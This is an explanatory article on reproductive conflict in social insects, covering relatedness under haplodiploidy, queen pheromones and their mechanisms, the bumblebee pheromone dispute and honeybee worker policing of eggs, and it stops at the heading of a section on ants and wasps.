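# Queen control, worker policing and reproductive monopoly in social insect colonies

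## Who can lay eggs in a colony, and whose eggs workers should prefer

Ants, termites and some of the bees and wasps live in colonies where one or a few individuals breed and the rest work. The honeybee, *Apis mellifera*, is the usual textbook case. A large colony holds a single queen and as many as 50,000 workers. The workers are females too, and they have ovaries that can produce eggs. Even so, Ratnieks and Helanterä (2009), in *The evolution of extreme altruism and inequality in insect societies*, put the queen's share at 100 per cent of the colony's females and 99.9 per cent of its males. (She lays roughly 500 to 3,000 eggs a day, by the estimates in *Development of germline progenitors in larval queen honeybee ovaries*.)

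The figure for males comes from a breeding experiment that Visscher published in 1989 and that Ratnieks describes in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. Visscher set up colonies whose queens had two copies of a recessive gene for pale body colour and had mated only with males carrying the normal dark version. All of these queens' sons were pale. Their daughters had one copy of each version, so half of the daughters' sons were dark. Any dark male therefore had to be a worker's son, which let Visscher screen thousands of males by eye. About one in a thousand males had a worker for a mother.

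Fewer than 1 in 1,000 honeybee workers tries to lay while a queen is present, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008). This needs explaining because natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself. A worker whose egg survives has a son, while a worker who never lays has no offspring, so selection would seem to favour laying. The workers' ovaries are not defective, since many workers start laying once a colony becomes queenless (has no living, laying queen).

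The honeybee is an extreme case, though, because its queen has an almost complete monopoly on reproduction. According to *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant*, workers produce males in queenright colonies (those with a laying queen) in 69 of the 90 species counted, and in some of these species they produce a large share of the males.

### Castes and the life of a colony

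Ants, bees and wasps belong to the insect order Hymenoptera, and in their societies only the females work. Females are either queens or workers, and in most species any female egg could grow into either. Males contribute to the colony only by mating with a young queen from another colony, if they succeed.

A typical colony starts when a young queen leaves the nest where she grew up, mates with one or more males, and founds her own nest. Her first offspring are workers. The colony later rears the males and new queens that will breed elsewhere. Bumblebee and yellowjacket wasp colonies complete this cycle in a single year, rearing workers in spring and early summer and breeders at the end of the season. Only the mated young queens survive the winter. Conflict starts in the late stage. For bumblebees, *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* lists egg eating,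 attacks and the killing of the queen by her workers.

Honeybee colonies last for years and multiply by swarming, in which a queen flies off with thousands of workers to start a new nest. A colony therefore needs only a handful of new queens a year, far fewer than the female larvae it feeds.

### Why an unmated worker has only sons

Hymenoptera determine sex by haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs become females, which are diploid (two sets of chromosomes). Unfertilised eggs become males, which are haploid (one set) and have no father.

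A female who never mates can still have sons, and most workers never mate. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017) explain in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera* that in many species the worker's sperm-storage organ has degenerated or the chamber that receives the male has shrunk. In some bees and wasps with simpler societies, a worker could mate but does not, because no males are around at that time of year or because she does not try. Queens and workers therefore usually compete over who produces the males. Workers in some ants do mate, however, and workers of the Cape honeybee can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs (thelytoky).

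Unlike Hymenoptera, termites are diploid in both sexes, usually have a king living alongside the queen, and have a more flexible division between breeders and helpers. A termite is equally related to its full siblings and its own offspring (0.5), so the unequal relatedness values that follow do not apply to termites.

### Hamilton's rule and the relatedness table

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

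Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, define *r* as the probability that one individual has a given gene if a relative is known to have it. A worker's *r* to each relative is therefore the probability that the relative shares a given gene of hers. The table assumes a single queen who mated once, with an unrelated male.

| Relative of the worker | Where the number comes from | Relatedness |
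|---|---|---|
| Full sister | Half her genes came from the father, who has one set and gives it whole to every daughter (½ × 1); the other half came from the mother, who gives a sister the same copy half the time (½ × ½) | 0.75 |
| Own son | She passes on one of her two copies | 0.5 |
| Full sister's son | The sister has the gene with probability 0.75 and passes it on half the time | 0.375 |
| Brother | He has no father, so the paternal half of her genes is absent (½ × 0); he has a maternal gene half the time (½ × ½) | 0.25 |

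These are "life-for-life" values, the convention in most of the literature and in the rest of this section. Lecturers and modellers often use regression relatedness instead, which measures how well one animal's genes predict another's. Ratnieks compares the two in *Kin value*. On the regression scale a full sister is still 0.75, but a son is 1 (all his genes come from his mother), a full sister's son is 0.75 and a brother is 0.5. Halving the regression figure for a male gives the life-for-life figure.

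The halving is there because males pass on less to later generations than females do. Suppose we tag every gene now carried by females. Sons get all their genes from their mothers and daughters get half from each parent, so in the next generation all the genes in males are tagged and half of those in females. The fractions then swing back and forth and settle at two-thirds in both sexes. Today's females therefore supply two-thirds of the distant gene pool, twice as much as today's males.

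That ratio holds only where queens lay all the male eggs. In general it is 1 plus the proportion of males that are queens' sons, so where workers produce all the males it falls to 1 to 1 and the halving no longer applies. This affects comparisons between brothers and sisters, but the ranking of sons, nephews and brothers does not change because all three get the same correction.

The 0.75 relatedness between sisters at the top of the table does not by itself explain why workers raise siblings instead of their own offspring, though it has often been taken to. Colonies raise brothers too, and Trivers and Hare pointed out that a worker who puts equal effort into both sexes has an average relatedness to them of (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. In their view, haplodiploidy favours helping only if workers raise more sisters than brothers or take over the production of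 males. On that reading, worker egg-laying is one of the ways in which natural selection could have favoured being a worker in the first place.

Biologists say that a worker "prefers" one kind of egg to another when selection favours workers that behave as though they had that preference. If the queen has mated once, a worker should prefer her own sons, then other workers' sons, then the queen's sons. The queen should prefer her own sons, which count 0.5 to her, to her daughters' sons, which count 0.25. She therefore loses half the value of a son whenever a worker's male egg replaces one of hers.

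Hamilton's rule also shows when a worker does better not to lay. If laying would reduce her work for the colony, she has to weigh one son, related to her by 0.5, against the relatives that work would have raised. She does better to lay if it would have raised one more brother (0.25), but not if it would have raised three (0.75 in total).

### What happens when the queen mates with several males

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which changes the workers' position a great deal. Two workers always share the queen as a mother, and that contributes 0.25. The father's contribution is 0.5 if they have the same father and nothing if they do not. With *k* fathers, each siring an equal share of the workers, the chance that two of them share a father is 1/*k*, and the average relatedness between workers is

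*r* = 0.25 + 0.5/*k*

That gives 0.75 for one father, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for ten. (Real fathers seldom have equal shares. The fix is to add up the squares of the shares and use the sum in place of 1/*k*. If one male sires half the workers and two others a quarter each, the sum is 0.375, as though there were about 2.7 equal fathers.)

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her average relatedness to the other workers, so it falls from 0.375 when the workers share one father to 0.25 with two fathers and 0.15 with ten. Her relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, stays at 0.25 because males have no father. With more than two fathers, workers are therefore more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and relatedness alone favours worker policing, in which workers destroy eggs laid by other workers or attack workers that are about to lay.

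A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5, however many males the queen has mated with. So each worker in a honeybee colony stands to gain from laying eggs herself and from the other workers not laying.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue that a relatedness of 0.3 in honeybees is far too low to explain, by itself, why hardly any worker lays. Kinship alone would lead some workers not to lay, but at least a large minority would still be expected to.

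### Two chances to breed

A female honeybee has two chances to reproduce. As a larva, she might develop into a queen, and if she becomes a worker instead, she might lay male eggs as an adult.

Only about one female honeybee larva in 10,000 becomes a queen, which is a poor outcome for the larvae. A larva that became queen would be related to her own daughters by 0.5. If a sister became queen instead, the larva would be related to that sister's daughters by 0.375 if they were full sisters, and by only 0.125 if they were half-sisters. The queen and the adult workers have little use for more than a few new queens, and they lose a worker for every surplus one. The adult workers have most of the power because they feed the larvae.

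Workers could also disagree over which larvae to raise as queens. A worker's relatedness to a full sister is 0.75 and to a half-sister 0.25, so workers with the same father should favour larvae that share that father. The University of Sussex's *C1139 Social Insects. Sex Allocation. Lecture 12* reports that such favouritism is weak or absent in honeybees and the other species studied so far, most likely because workers cannot tell who their full sisters are.

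The adults with a stake in whether a worker lays eggs are that worker, the other workers, and the queen. The queen opposes worker egg-laying in every species. Whether the other workers oppose it depends partly on how many males the queen mated with.

A worker's ability to lay eggs also depends on her development as a larva. Her ovaries consist of ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, and *Reproductive Cessation and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Honeybee Workers* reports that their number depends on the food she got as a larva and whether a queen was present at the time. Ovary activation, when resting ovaries begin to produce eggs, happens in adulthood. It depends on the queen, the presence of brood and the jobs the worker does, but workers with more ovarioles are also more likely to activate their ovaries.

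Unlike honeybee workers, adult females of some species, such as paper wasps, may also be able to mate and take over from the queen, or leave and found a nest alone.

### What "queen control" runs together

The older term "queen control" combines three questions: who gains from the reproductive monopoly, what cue makes workers refrain from laying eggs, and who enforces the monopoly. For honeybee colonies, the term wrongly suggests that the answer to all three is the queen.

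Take the gains. A queen clearly profits when her sons replace her grandsons, and Olejarz and colleagues worked out how much the colony can lose before it stops being worth her while. Let *p* be the share of males that are the queen's sons before she suppresses her workers and *p*′ the share afterwards, and let *r* and *r*′ here stand for the colony's output of young queens and males before and after. A gene that makes queens suppress their workers spreads from rarity if

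*r*′/*r* > 1 − (*p*′ − *p*)/(2 + *p* + *p*′)

If workers would otherwise mother half the males and the queen stops them completely, the right-hand side is 6/7, so the gene spreads even if suppression reduces the colony's output by up to about 14 per cent. The condition does not depend on how many males the queen has mated with, although that number matters a lot to her workers. *Power over reproduction in social hymenoptera* (Beekman and Ratnieks, 2003) makes the general point that different parties in a colony have different reproductive optima. A monopoly can suit the queen and most of her workers, even though each worker would do better if she were the exception, or it can suit the queen alone.

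*Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* notes that open aggression by queens is very rare in social insects and seems to occur only in very small colonies. More often, workers respond to a queen pheromone, a chemical given off by a fertile queen that changes their physiology or behaviour and above all keeps their ovaries inactive. The queen could be using it to coerce her workers or only to inform them. Olejarz and colleagues propose a test in principle, which is to ask whether a mutation that makes workers immune to the pheromone, so that they lay again, would spread. If it spreads, the pheromone was coercing them. If it dies out, holding back was in the workers' own interest and the pheromone was an honest signal, one that stays reliable because a false version is impossible to produce or would bring no net benefit.

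Either the queen or other workers may stop workers from reproducing. In a small nest the queen can eat her workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them, but one queen cannot patrol 50,000 workers. In honeybees, other workers kill 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs, according to the University of Sussex. There may also be no enforcer, because workers do not try to lay. Olejarz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mutation: one makes a worker destroy other workers' eggs, one makes a worker give up laying, and one makes a queen suppress her workers. Any of them could produce a colony in which nearly every male is the queen's son, so we cannot tell which is at work by counting whose sons grow up, as Visscher did.

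## How queen pheromones keep workers from laying

Biologists know queen pheromones better in the honeybee than in any other social insect.

### How the honeybee signal spreads

The best-known source of queen pheromones is a pair of glands next to the queen's mandibles (jaws). Their main product is a fatty acid, 9-ODA. It was the first honeybee pheromone with a role in the colony to be identified. In 1988 Slessor and colleagues reported four more compounds from the same glands: two mirror-image forms of a related acid, 9-HDA, and two smaller molecules, HOB and HVA. These five compounds make up queen mandibular pheromone. 9-ODA alone attracts workers only weakly. The other four strengthen its effect, as do a few compounds from elsewhere on the queen's body, such as methyl oleate.

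Maisonnasse, Alaux and colleagues (2010), in *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication*, describe how the queen's pheromone mixture spreads through the colony. It attracts young workers, who gather around the queen in a "retinue" of about ten and feed her, lick her and touch her with their antennae. These attendants then pass the pheromone to other workers, including ones that never meet the queen, by touching antennae, by body contact and by sharing food mouth to mouth. As a colony grows, the pheromone spreads less efficiently, and workers then start building the cells in which new queens develop.

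Workers probably smell 9-ODA with the odour receptor AmOR11, according to Oliveira, Oi and colleagues (2015) in *The origin and evolution of queen and fertility signals in Corbiculate bees*. HVA may bypass smell and act directly on workers' receptors for dopamine, a messenger molecule in the nervous system, according to evidence reviewed by Ge, Ge and colleagues (2020) in *Pheromonal Regulation of the Reproductive Division of Labor in Social Insects*.

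Queen mandibular pheromone suppresses the ovaries of caged worker honeybees. Duncan, Hyink and Dearden (2016), in *Notch signalling mediates reproductive constraint in the adult worker honeybee*, kept newly emerged workers in cages for ten days in late summer, when workers are most inclined to lay. Of those kept without pheromone, 28 per cent developed fully active ovaries, compared with 5 per cent of those caged with a strip of synthetic pheromone.

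Even without a queen, most workers did not lay eggs. In whole colonies that cannot raise a new queen, about one worker in three starts laying. Larvae also give off chemicals that keep workers' ovaries inactive, so workers in a colony that has lost its queen but still has brood remain partly inhibited.

### Inside the worker

The germarium, a region near the tip of each ovariole, holds the stem cells and the youngest egg cells. Duncan and colleagues suspected that the pheromone acts there through Notch, a receptor protein that many kinds of animals use to control how cells develop. When a protein on a neighbouring cell binds to Notch, an enzyme cuts the receptor. The freed inner part then moves into the nucleus and changes which genes are active.

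In workers from queenright colonies, Duncan and colleagues found the inner part of the Notch receptor in the nuclei of the germarium cells, so the pathway was on. In queenless workers and in queens, it was almost absent from the front of the germarium. The activity of *numb*, a gene whose protein can cause cells to break down Notch, had roughly doubled in queenless workers before their ovaries looked any different. Duncan and colleagues propose that the queen's pheromone holds egg cells back by keeping *numb* activity low and Notch active. Under this proposal, *numb* activity rises once the queen is gone, the receptor disappears from the germarium and egg production can begin.

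To test whether Notch holds the ovaries back, researchers fed caged workers DAPT, a drug that blocks the enzyme that cuts the receptor. About 15 per cent of workers given both the pheromone and the drug had fully active ovaries, against 5 per cent with the pheromone alone and 28 per cent with neither. The drug therefore undid a bit less than half of the pheromone's effect, possibly because it did not shut the pathway down completely or because the pheromone also works by other routes. In a separate midsummer experiment without any pheromone, DAPT raised the share of workers with fully active ovaries from 5 to 14 per cent, so Notch restrains the ovaries to some degree even without a queen signal. It remains unclear whether the pheromone reaches the ovary itself or works through the antennae and brain.

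Dopamine may be one such link between brain and ovary. In *Queen Loss Remodels Brain Dopamine and Hormonal Pathways During Worker Ovary Activation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the queens from three colonies and waited until workers were laying. They then added marked, newly emerged workers to these colonies and to three that still had queens, and dissected the marked bees two weeks later. Brain dopamine varied with the state of the workers' ovaries more than with the absence of the queen. Workers with inactive ovaries had the same amount whether or not there was a queen, but in the queenless colonies the amount was higher in workers with partly active ovaries and highest in those with fully active ones.

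As the ovaries became active, their gene for one dopamine receptor, DOP1, became about twice as active, while the gene for another, DOP3, fell to about half its level in queenright workers. DOP1 usually stimulates a cell and DOP3 usually damps it down, so an active ovary may respond to dopamine differently from a resting one. Genes involved in making and responding to juvenile hormone and 20-hydroxyecdysone, the main hormones of insect reproduction, also became more active. Several ovarian genes in the 20-hydroxyecdysone pathway were already more active in queenless workers whose ovaries had not yet changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that losing the queen prepares many workers to lay but only some go on to do so, which would fit the one-in-three figure.

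But these are correlations from a single day, so they cannot show whether dopamine activates the ovaries or rises because the ovaries are active. Each group had only three samples, and each sample mixed bees from several colonies, which hides any differences between colonies. Feeding experiments are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. In 2003 Dombroski and colleagues found that extra dopamine in the food made more queenless workers activate their ovaries, but in 2025 Knapp and colleagues found no effect, with or without a queen.

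### Queens without mandibular glands

If 9-ODA and the other mandibular gland compounds were the whole signal, a queen without those glands should have little influence on her workers. Maisonnasse and colleagues removed the glands from young virgin queens one or two days after they emerged, before the glands release anything. Other queens had the same operation but kept their glands. Each queen then spent 15 days in a cage with 150 newly emerged workers, and further cages had no queen. The researchers dissected 1,100 workers, 20 from each of 55 cages, and the person who scored the ovaries did not know which cage a bee had come from.

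| Cage | Workers with no ovary activation | Workers with advanced ovary activation |
|---|---|---|
| Queen with mandibular glands | 81% | 4% |
| Queen without mandibular glands | 82% | 3% |
| No queen | 52% | 28% |

The queens without glands attracted as many attendants as the intact queens, and their workers built worker-sized cells, whereas queenless workers built the larger cells used for males.

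Velthuis and Van Es had reported much the same about ovaries years earlier, but they had not checked whether traces of the gland's products remained on the queens. Maisonnasse and colleagues checked and found no detectable 9-ODA in the queens without glands, compared with about 159 micrograms in an intact queen. The queens without glands still had about a quarter of the normal amount of 9-HDA and as much HOB as usual, so the queen must also make these two compounds somewhere else.

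A queen does not need 9-ODA to keep workers' ovaries inactive, though it may still have an effect. The suppression in the experiment may have come from 9-HDA and HOB, which are also in the mandibular pheromone. Maisonnasse and colleagues describe the signal as redundant, meaning that several of the queen's chemicals do the same job and losing one makes little difference. They list other candidates, including compounds from glands on the queen's back. Ethyl palmitate can suppress ovaries, but it takes about 5,400 nanograms per worker and a queen makes only about 330, so it could be at most a small part of the mixture.

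All of these queens were virgins. Mated queens also make HVA, which is not detectable in virgins, and their mixture differs in other ways. The experiment therefore does not show how much each compound matters in a normal colony.

### Hydrocarbons in ants, wasps and bumblebees

Queens of many other species seem to rely on cuticular hydrocarbons, the waxy compounds that cover an insect's body. These hardly evaporate, so a worker has to touch the queen, or come very close, to detect them. According to *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants*, the compound that regulates worker sterility in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, is 3-methylhentriacontane. It is a chain of 31 carbon atoms with one more attached near one end.

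In 2014 Van Oystaeyen and colleagues claimed much more broadly that ants, wasps and bumblebees share a conserved class of queen pheromones. Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2017) summarise the evidence in *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees*. Across 64 species, the chemicals distinguishing fertile from infertile females were most often saturated hydrocarbons, which have only single bonds between their carbon atoms. The link between these compounds and fertility seemed to go back to the common ancestor of ants, bees and wasps, a solitary insect that lived about 145 million years ago. If so, queens would not have had to evolve a new signal, because fertile females already smelled different and workers' responses evolved around that difference.

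The comparison across species shows which chemicals are associated with fertility, but only experiments can show that they affect workers. By 2017, synthetic versions of queen hydrocarbons had changed workers' ovaries in seven species. Ge and colleagues think this is too few for a general rule. They add that researchers may have favoured hydrocarbons over compounds from glands because hydrocarbons are abundant and easy to detect. In most of these species, workers carry smaller amounts of the same hydrocarbons as the queen, so in a large colony the workers' combined hydrocarbons could mask hers.

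Bees also fit the pattern less well than ants and wasps. Oliveira and colleagues compared 16 solitary and social bee species and found fertility-linked compounds of 12 chemical types. Some of these, including straight-chain hydrocarbons, probably signalled or accompanied fertility in the solitary ancestors of bees. Keto acids such as 9-ODA occurred only in particular lineages. 9-ODA also attracts males to honeybee queens on their mating flights, so it may have been a sex pheromone before it affected workers.

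Chemical suppression also occurs outside Hymenoptera, in termites, which have a hydrocarbon royal pheromone, and in naked mole-rats, whose queens produce isopropyl myristate. In *A queen odour mediates reproductive suppression in a eusocial mammal*, Khallaf, Hart and colleagues (2026) found that daily doses of this compound stopped a queenless mole-rat colony from replacing its queen.

### The bumblebee dispute

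The strongest disagreement about the conserved class concerns bumblebees. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, the proposed queen pheromone is pentacosane, a straight chain of 25 carbon atoms. Two experiments supported this proposal. In one, queenless workers given pentacosane more often resorbed their egg cells, breaking them down before laying. In the other, treated workers had fewer developing egg cells.

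Amsalem and colleagues then tested pentacosane and two similar hydrocarbons on a North American species, *Bombus impatiens*, and found no effect on egg-laying or on the size of workers' egg cells. All three increased resorption of egg cells, but in this species workers that resorbed more also tended to lay more. Amsalem and colleagues therefore doubted that resorption was a sensible measure of suppression, which also weakened the evidence from one of the original experiments.

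Padilla, Amsalem and colleagues (2016) also studied this species in *Chemical communication is not sufficient to explain reproductive inhibition in the bumblebee*. They kept groups of three young workers with brood and either a free queen, a queen in a small mesh cage, or no queen. Workers could touch the caged queen through the mesh and did so about four times every ten minutes. After ten days, only the workers with a free queen had inactive ovaries. Air from a colony with a queen had no detectable effect on workers' ovaries either. Padilla and colleagues concluded that the queen has to approach and interact with her workers to stop them reproducing, and that her chemicals play a supporting role at most. Their experiments could reliably detect a halving of egg-cell size but might have missed a weaker chemical effect.

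In 2017, Holman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2014 claim, replied to the failed replication. They pointed out that the treatments had uneven mixes of workers from different colonies, which differed in worker size, and larger workers lay more eggs. To test whether workers must learn to respond to a queen, Amsalem and colleagues had also compared workers that had lived with a queen to workers that had not, but these two sets of workers also differed in age and size. Treatments averaged 13.6 groups of workers, with as few as 4, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The lower dose was about one ten-thousandth of the amount of hydrocarbons on a live queen.

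They then reanalysed the same data, allowing for body size. Workers that had lived with a queen laid half as many eggs at the high dose of pentacosane and took 55 per cent longer to start. Among workers that had not lived with a queen, all three hydrocarbons at the high dose reduced the share with fully active ovaries. Egg-cell size did not change significantly. Pentacosane affected a different measure in each set of workers, and Holman and colleagues suggested after the fact that this was because the inexperienced workers were too young to have laid many eggs by the end of the experiment. They called the results patchy and their own reanalysis "not decisive", but it does show that the original experiment could not rule out an effect of the pheromone.

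Orlova and Amsalem (2021), in *Bumble bee queen pheromones are context-dependent*, tried to explain why the chemicals work in some experiments and not in others. They washed the hydrocarbons off virgin queens, young laying queens and old laying queens, and gave each extract to pairs of *B. impatiens* workers on a piece of glass, on the back of a live virgin queen, or on a live virgin queen with fresh eggs added to the cage every other day. After seven days, egg cells were smallest in workers with the queen and eggs, larger in workers with the queen alone, and largest in workers with the glass. Eggs without a queen made no significant difference.

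Orlova and Amsalem concluded that a mature queen's chemicals suppress workers only in a realistic setting, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The type of extract mattered only when it was applied to a live virgin queen caged without eggs, where extract from laying queens suppressed workers more than extract from virgins did. When the cage held both a queen and eggs, the two extracts worked equally well. No cage held a live queen with no extract or with only the solvent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chemicals from that of the queen herself. At least in *B. impatiens*, the queen's presence seems to cause most of the suppression, and her hydrocarbons seem to add to it.

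### Suppression or honest signal

None of this shows whether the pheromone suppresses workers against their own interests or is an honest signal that they obey because doing so benefits them. Olejarz and colleagues proposed a test using workers immune to the pheromone, which would distinguish between the two explanations but is hard to carry out. Researchers have mostly looked instead for the evolutionary traces each process would leave.

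If queens use pheromones to suppress workers against the workers' own interests, immunity to the pheromones should spread among workers. Selection would then favour queens with a stronger or different pheromone, then workers immune to that one, and so on. This arms race should produce complicated mixtures that differ even between closely related species, and a queen should have little influence on another species' workers. If the pheromone is instead an honest signal, it should change slowly because it is not under this pressure, and workers should respond to queens of related species.

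In the *Temnothorax* study, researchers tested both predictions by swapping worker pupae between colonies of four small ant species, so that workers emerged in nests with a queen of another species. No workers had active ovaries when they lived with a queen of their own species, but several workers in every queenless colony activated theirs within six weeks. Results in the mixed colonies fell in between and depended on which species supplied the queen. *T. unifasciatus* workers laid readily in nests with a *T. nylanderi* queen, and genetic markers showed that they were the mothers of 165 of the 191 males in five such colonies. *T. nylanderi* workers, however, seemed to respond to a *T. unifasciatus* queen.

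The chemical evidence was just as mixed. Queens' hydrocarbons differed more between species than workers' did in four of the six pairings, but not by much. An arms race could explain this, and so could selection for queens that attract males of the right species. *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* leans towards the view that the pheromone is an honest signal, because workers responded at least partly to foreign queens. But neither the arms-race nor the honest-signal hypothesis specifies how fast the pheromone should change, so it is hard to tell which one an intermediate result supports.

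The honeybee provides the best case for suppression. Its pheromone is a complicated mixture from several glands, as expected from an arms race. It reduces ovary size and egg numbers in fruit flies, which have no queens and so cannot have evolved to respond to one. Ge and colleagues infer that the pheromone may exploit old pathways that control reproduction in many insects. Notch, which also has several roles in fruit fly ovaries, would be a plausible example. The pheromone also suppresses egg-laying in bumblebees, including queens, so a honeybee queen presumably has some immunity to her own pheromone.

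But the fruit fly result shows only that the pheromone can suppress an insect that gains nothing from responding, not that honeybee workers lose by responding. Since other workers destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs, a honeybee worker gives up very little by not laying, and selection for immunity to the pheromone would be weak. The two readings also overlap, because a pheromone could accurately show that the queen is fertile and still hold workers back more than is in their interest.

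### What could keep the signal honest

An honest signal of fertility needs something to prevent cheating. A worker that could smell like a queen without being fertile might stop her sisters from laying, or escape their attacks. One proposed safeguard is hormonal pleiotropy, in which a single hormone controls both egg production and the signal, so a female cannot easily change one without changing the other.

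Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017), in *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, tested whether juvenile hormone affects queen pheromones in the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, where four hydrocarbons act as queen pheromones. They treated workers with methoprene, a synthetic stand-in for juvenile hormone, or with precocene, which blocks the hormone. Thirteen days later, methoprene had made the workers' hydrocarbons more like those of queens. Workers with developed ovaries produced more of all four queen pheromones than untreated workers did. Precocene tended to have the opposite effect. Laying queens had 325 times as much juvenile hormone in their blood as workers and 88 times as much as virgin queens, which suggests that the hormone is also linked to egg production, though there were only five samples in each group.

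However, methoprene made workers smell more like queens without making their ovaries more active, which leaves a gap in the argument. Treated workers with undeveloped ovaries still produced more of two of the four queen pheromones. Their scent was close to a false signal of fertility, which the shared hormone should prevent.

Oi, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers*, reexamined the question with a finer measure, the size of each worker's largest egg cell. In 290 workers from six nests, egg cells were larger after methoprene than after precocene. Neither group differed significantly from workers that had received only the solvent, so the evidence that the hormone raises fertility in workers is still weak. More of the methoprene-treated workers died during the experiment. If extra juvenile hormone harms workers, that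 harm could discourage false signals, but the dose may just have been toxic.

One of the wasp's four queen pheromones, 3-methylnonacosane, also coats the queen's eggs, and workers use it to distinguish her eggs from eggs laid by other workers.

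## How workers tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid eggs

Biologists test egg recognition by putting eggs of known origin into a colony and counting how many survive. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) used this method in *Worker policing in the honeybee* to show that honeybee workers selectively destroy worker-laid eggs, and most later studies have used it too.

### The egg-removal test

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, shut a queen on a comb of male-sized cells for 24 hours, then replaced some of her eggs with worker-laid eggs from a queenless colony. He put the comb into a queenright colony and counted the remaining worker-laid eggs every 15 minutes for two hours. He did this with 92 eggs in two colonies. The workers removed about 2.6 per cent of the remaining worker-laid eggs each minute, so half were gone after 27 minutes.

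Workers cannot keep discriminating this strongly between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs for the three days an egg takes to hatch, because then practically no workers' sons would grow up, and a few do. Visscher suggests that the difference between the two kinds of egg may fade, that some worker-laid eggs may be more acceptable from the start, or that workers may be less choosy about older eggs. Workers do not discriminate between larvae, so an egg that hatches is safe from policing.

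Visscher used the removal rate to estimate the share of male eggs that workers lay. He collected nearly 2,000 newly laid male eggs from four queenright colonies and used an enzyme to look for worker-laid eggs, since a young egg contains only its mother's version of the enzyme. Twelve eggs had a version that their colony's queen lacked. After correcting for workers with the same version as the queen, and for eggs that other workers had already removed, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs. Because the estimate is based on so few eggs, anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit his data.

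A removal test needs several controls. Moving an egg with forceps can damage it. In *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* (2009), eggs moved this way hatched less often than eggs left in their comb. Researchers therefore have to handle queen-laid and worker-laid eggs the same way. They should also incubate a sample of each, in case workers are only removing eggs that would never have hatched.

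Colony of origin also matters, because an egg may smell foreign. Workers of the ant *Formica fusca* destroy eggs from other colonies, whether queens or workers laid them, more often than worker-laid eggs from their own colony. In this species, comparing foreign worker-laid eggs with the home queen's eggs would mostly measure the effect of foreignness. Researchers usually avoid this problem by taking both kinds of egg from other colonies.

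Researchers usually get worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies, where workers lay plenty of them, but these eggs may differ from those that workers lay while a queen is present.

### The honeybee's missing mark

Honeybee workers accept queen-laid eggs even from other colonies, so they must recognise something that queens' eggs have in common. In the 1990s Ratnieks proposed that the queen marks her eggs with a pheromone. The most likely source seemed to be the Dufour's gland, which is in the abdomen close to the sting. According to *The Pheromone Landscape of Apis mellifera*, this gland produces hydrocarbons in workers, but in queens it also produces long-chain esters (compounds of an acid and an alcohol), small amounts of which are present on the surface of queens' eggs.

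When a honeybee colony loses its queen and workers start laying, their Dufour's glands also produce the queen's esters. Researchers use these workers' eggs in removal tests, and queenright colonies still destroy them. Either the esters do not protect an egg or laying workers put too little on it. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020), later research points to other compounds, which nobody has yet identified. Queens' eggs also have different hydrocarbons from workers' eggs, but *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* reports that these seem to matter little for policing in honeybees.

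The esters may still contribute. In rare honeybee lineages whose workers lay eggs that escape policing, those eggs have high levels of the queen's esters.

### Are workers only clearing out dead eggs?

Workers would not need a mark to tell eggs apart if most worker-laid eggs were dead. In *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*, Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004) put combs of eggs into wire-mesh pockets that bees could not enter and hung them in the brood nests of strong colonies. They found that 81 per cent of the queen-laid eggs hatched, compared with 22.8 per cent of the worker-laid eggs. On this view, worker policing is simply the hygienic removal of dead eggs.

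Beekman and Oldroyd tested the hygiene explanation in 2005 by killing eggs with carbon dioxide. Workers did not remove the dead eggs any faster than untreated eggs, most of which were alive. This is the most direct evidence against the explanation because it separates the effect of an egg being dead from the effect of which female laid it.

The numbers do not fit the hygiene explanation either. Workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, but only about 0.1 per cent of adult males are workers' sons. If worker-laid eggs differed only in hatching less often (22.8 per cent, against 81 per cent for the queen's), workers' sons would still make up about 2 per cent of adult males, some 20 times the share Visscher found.

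Studies disagree about whether queen-laid and worker-laid eggs hatch at different rates. Two earlier studies found either no difference or a slightly higher rate for worker-laid eggs, while another found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often. *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* attributes much of this disagreement to worker-laid eggs drying out more easily. Researchers incubated both kinds at three levels of humidity. Among eggs not moved with forceps, queen-laid eggs hatched more often at 30 per cent humidity, but there was no significant difference at 75 or 99 per cent. Ratnieks and Visscher, who found no difference, had kept their eggs in nearly saturated air.

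It is not clear which of these conditions is closest to a real nest. The air between combs in the middle of the brood nest usually has a humidity of around 40 per cent, which would favour queen-laid eggs. But male cells are mostly at the edge of the nest, where the air is slightly damper, and workers sometimes put drops of water in cells. Workers might also be able to detect that an egg is drying out before it dies, but nobody has tested this.

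### Marks on the eggs of ants and wasps

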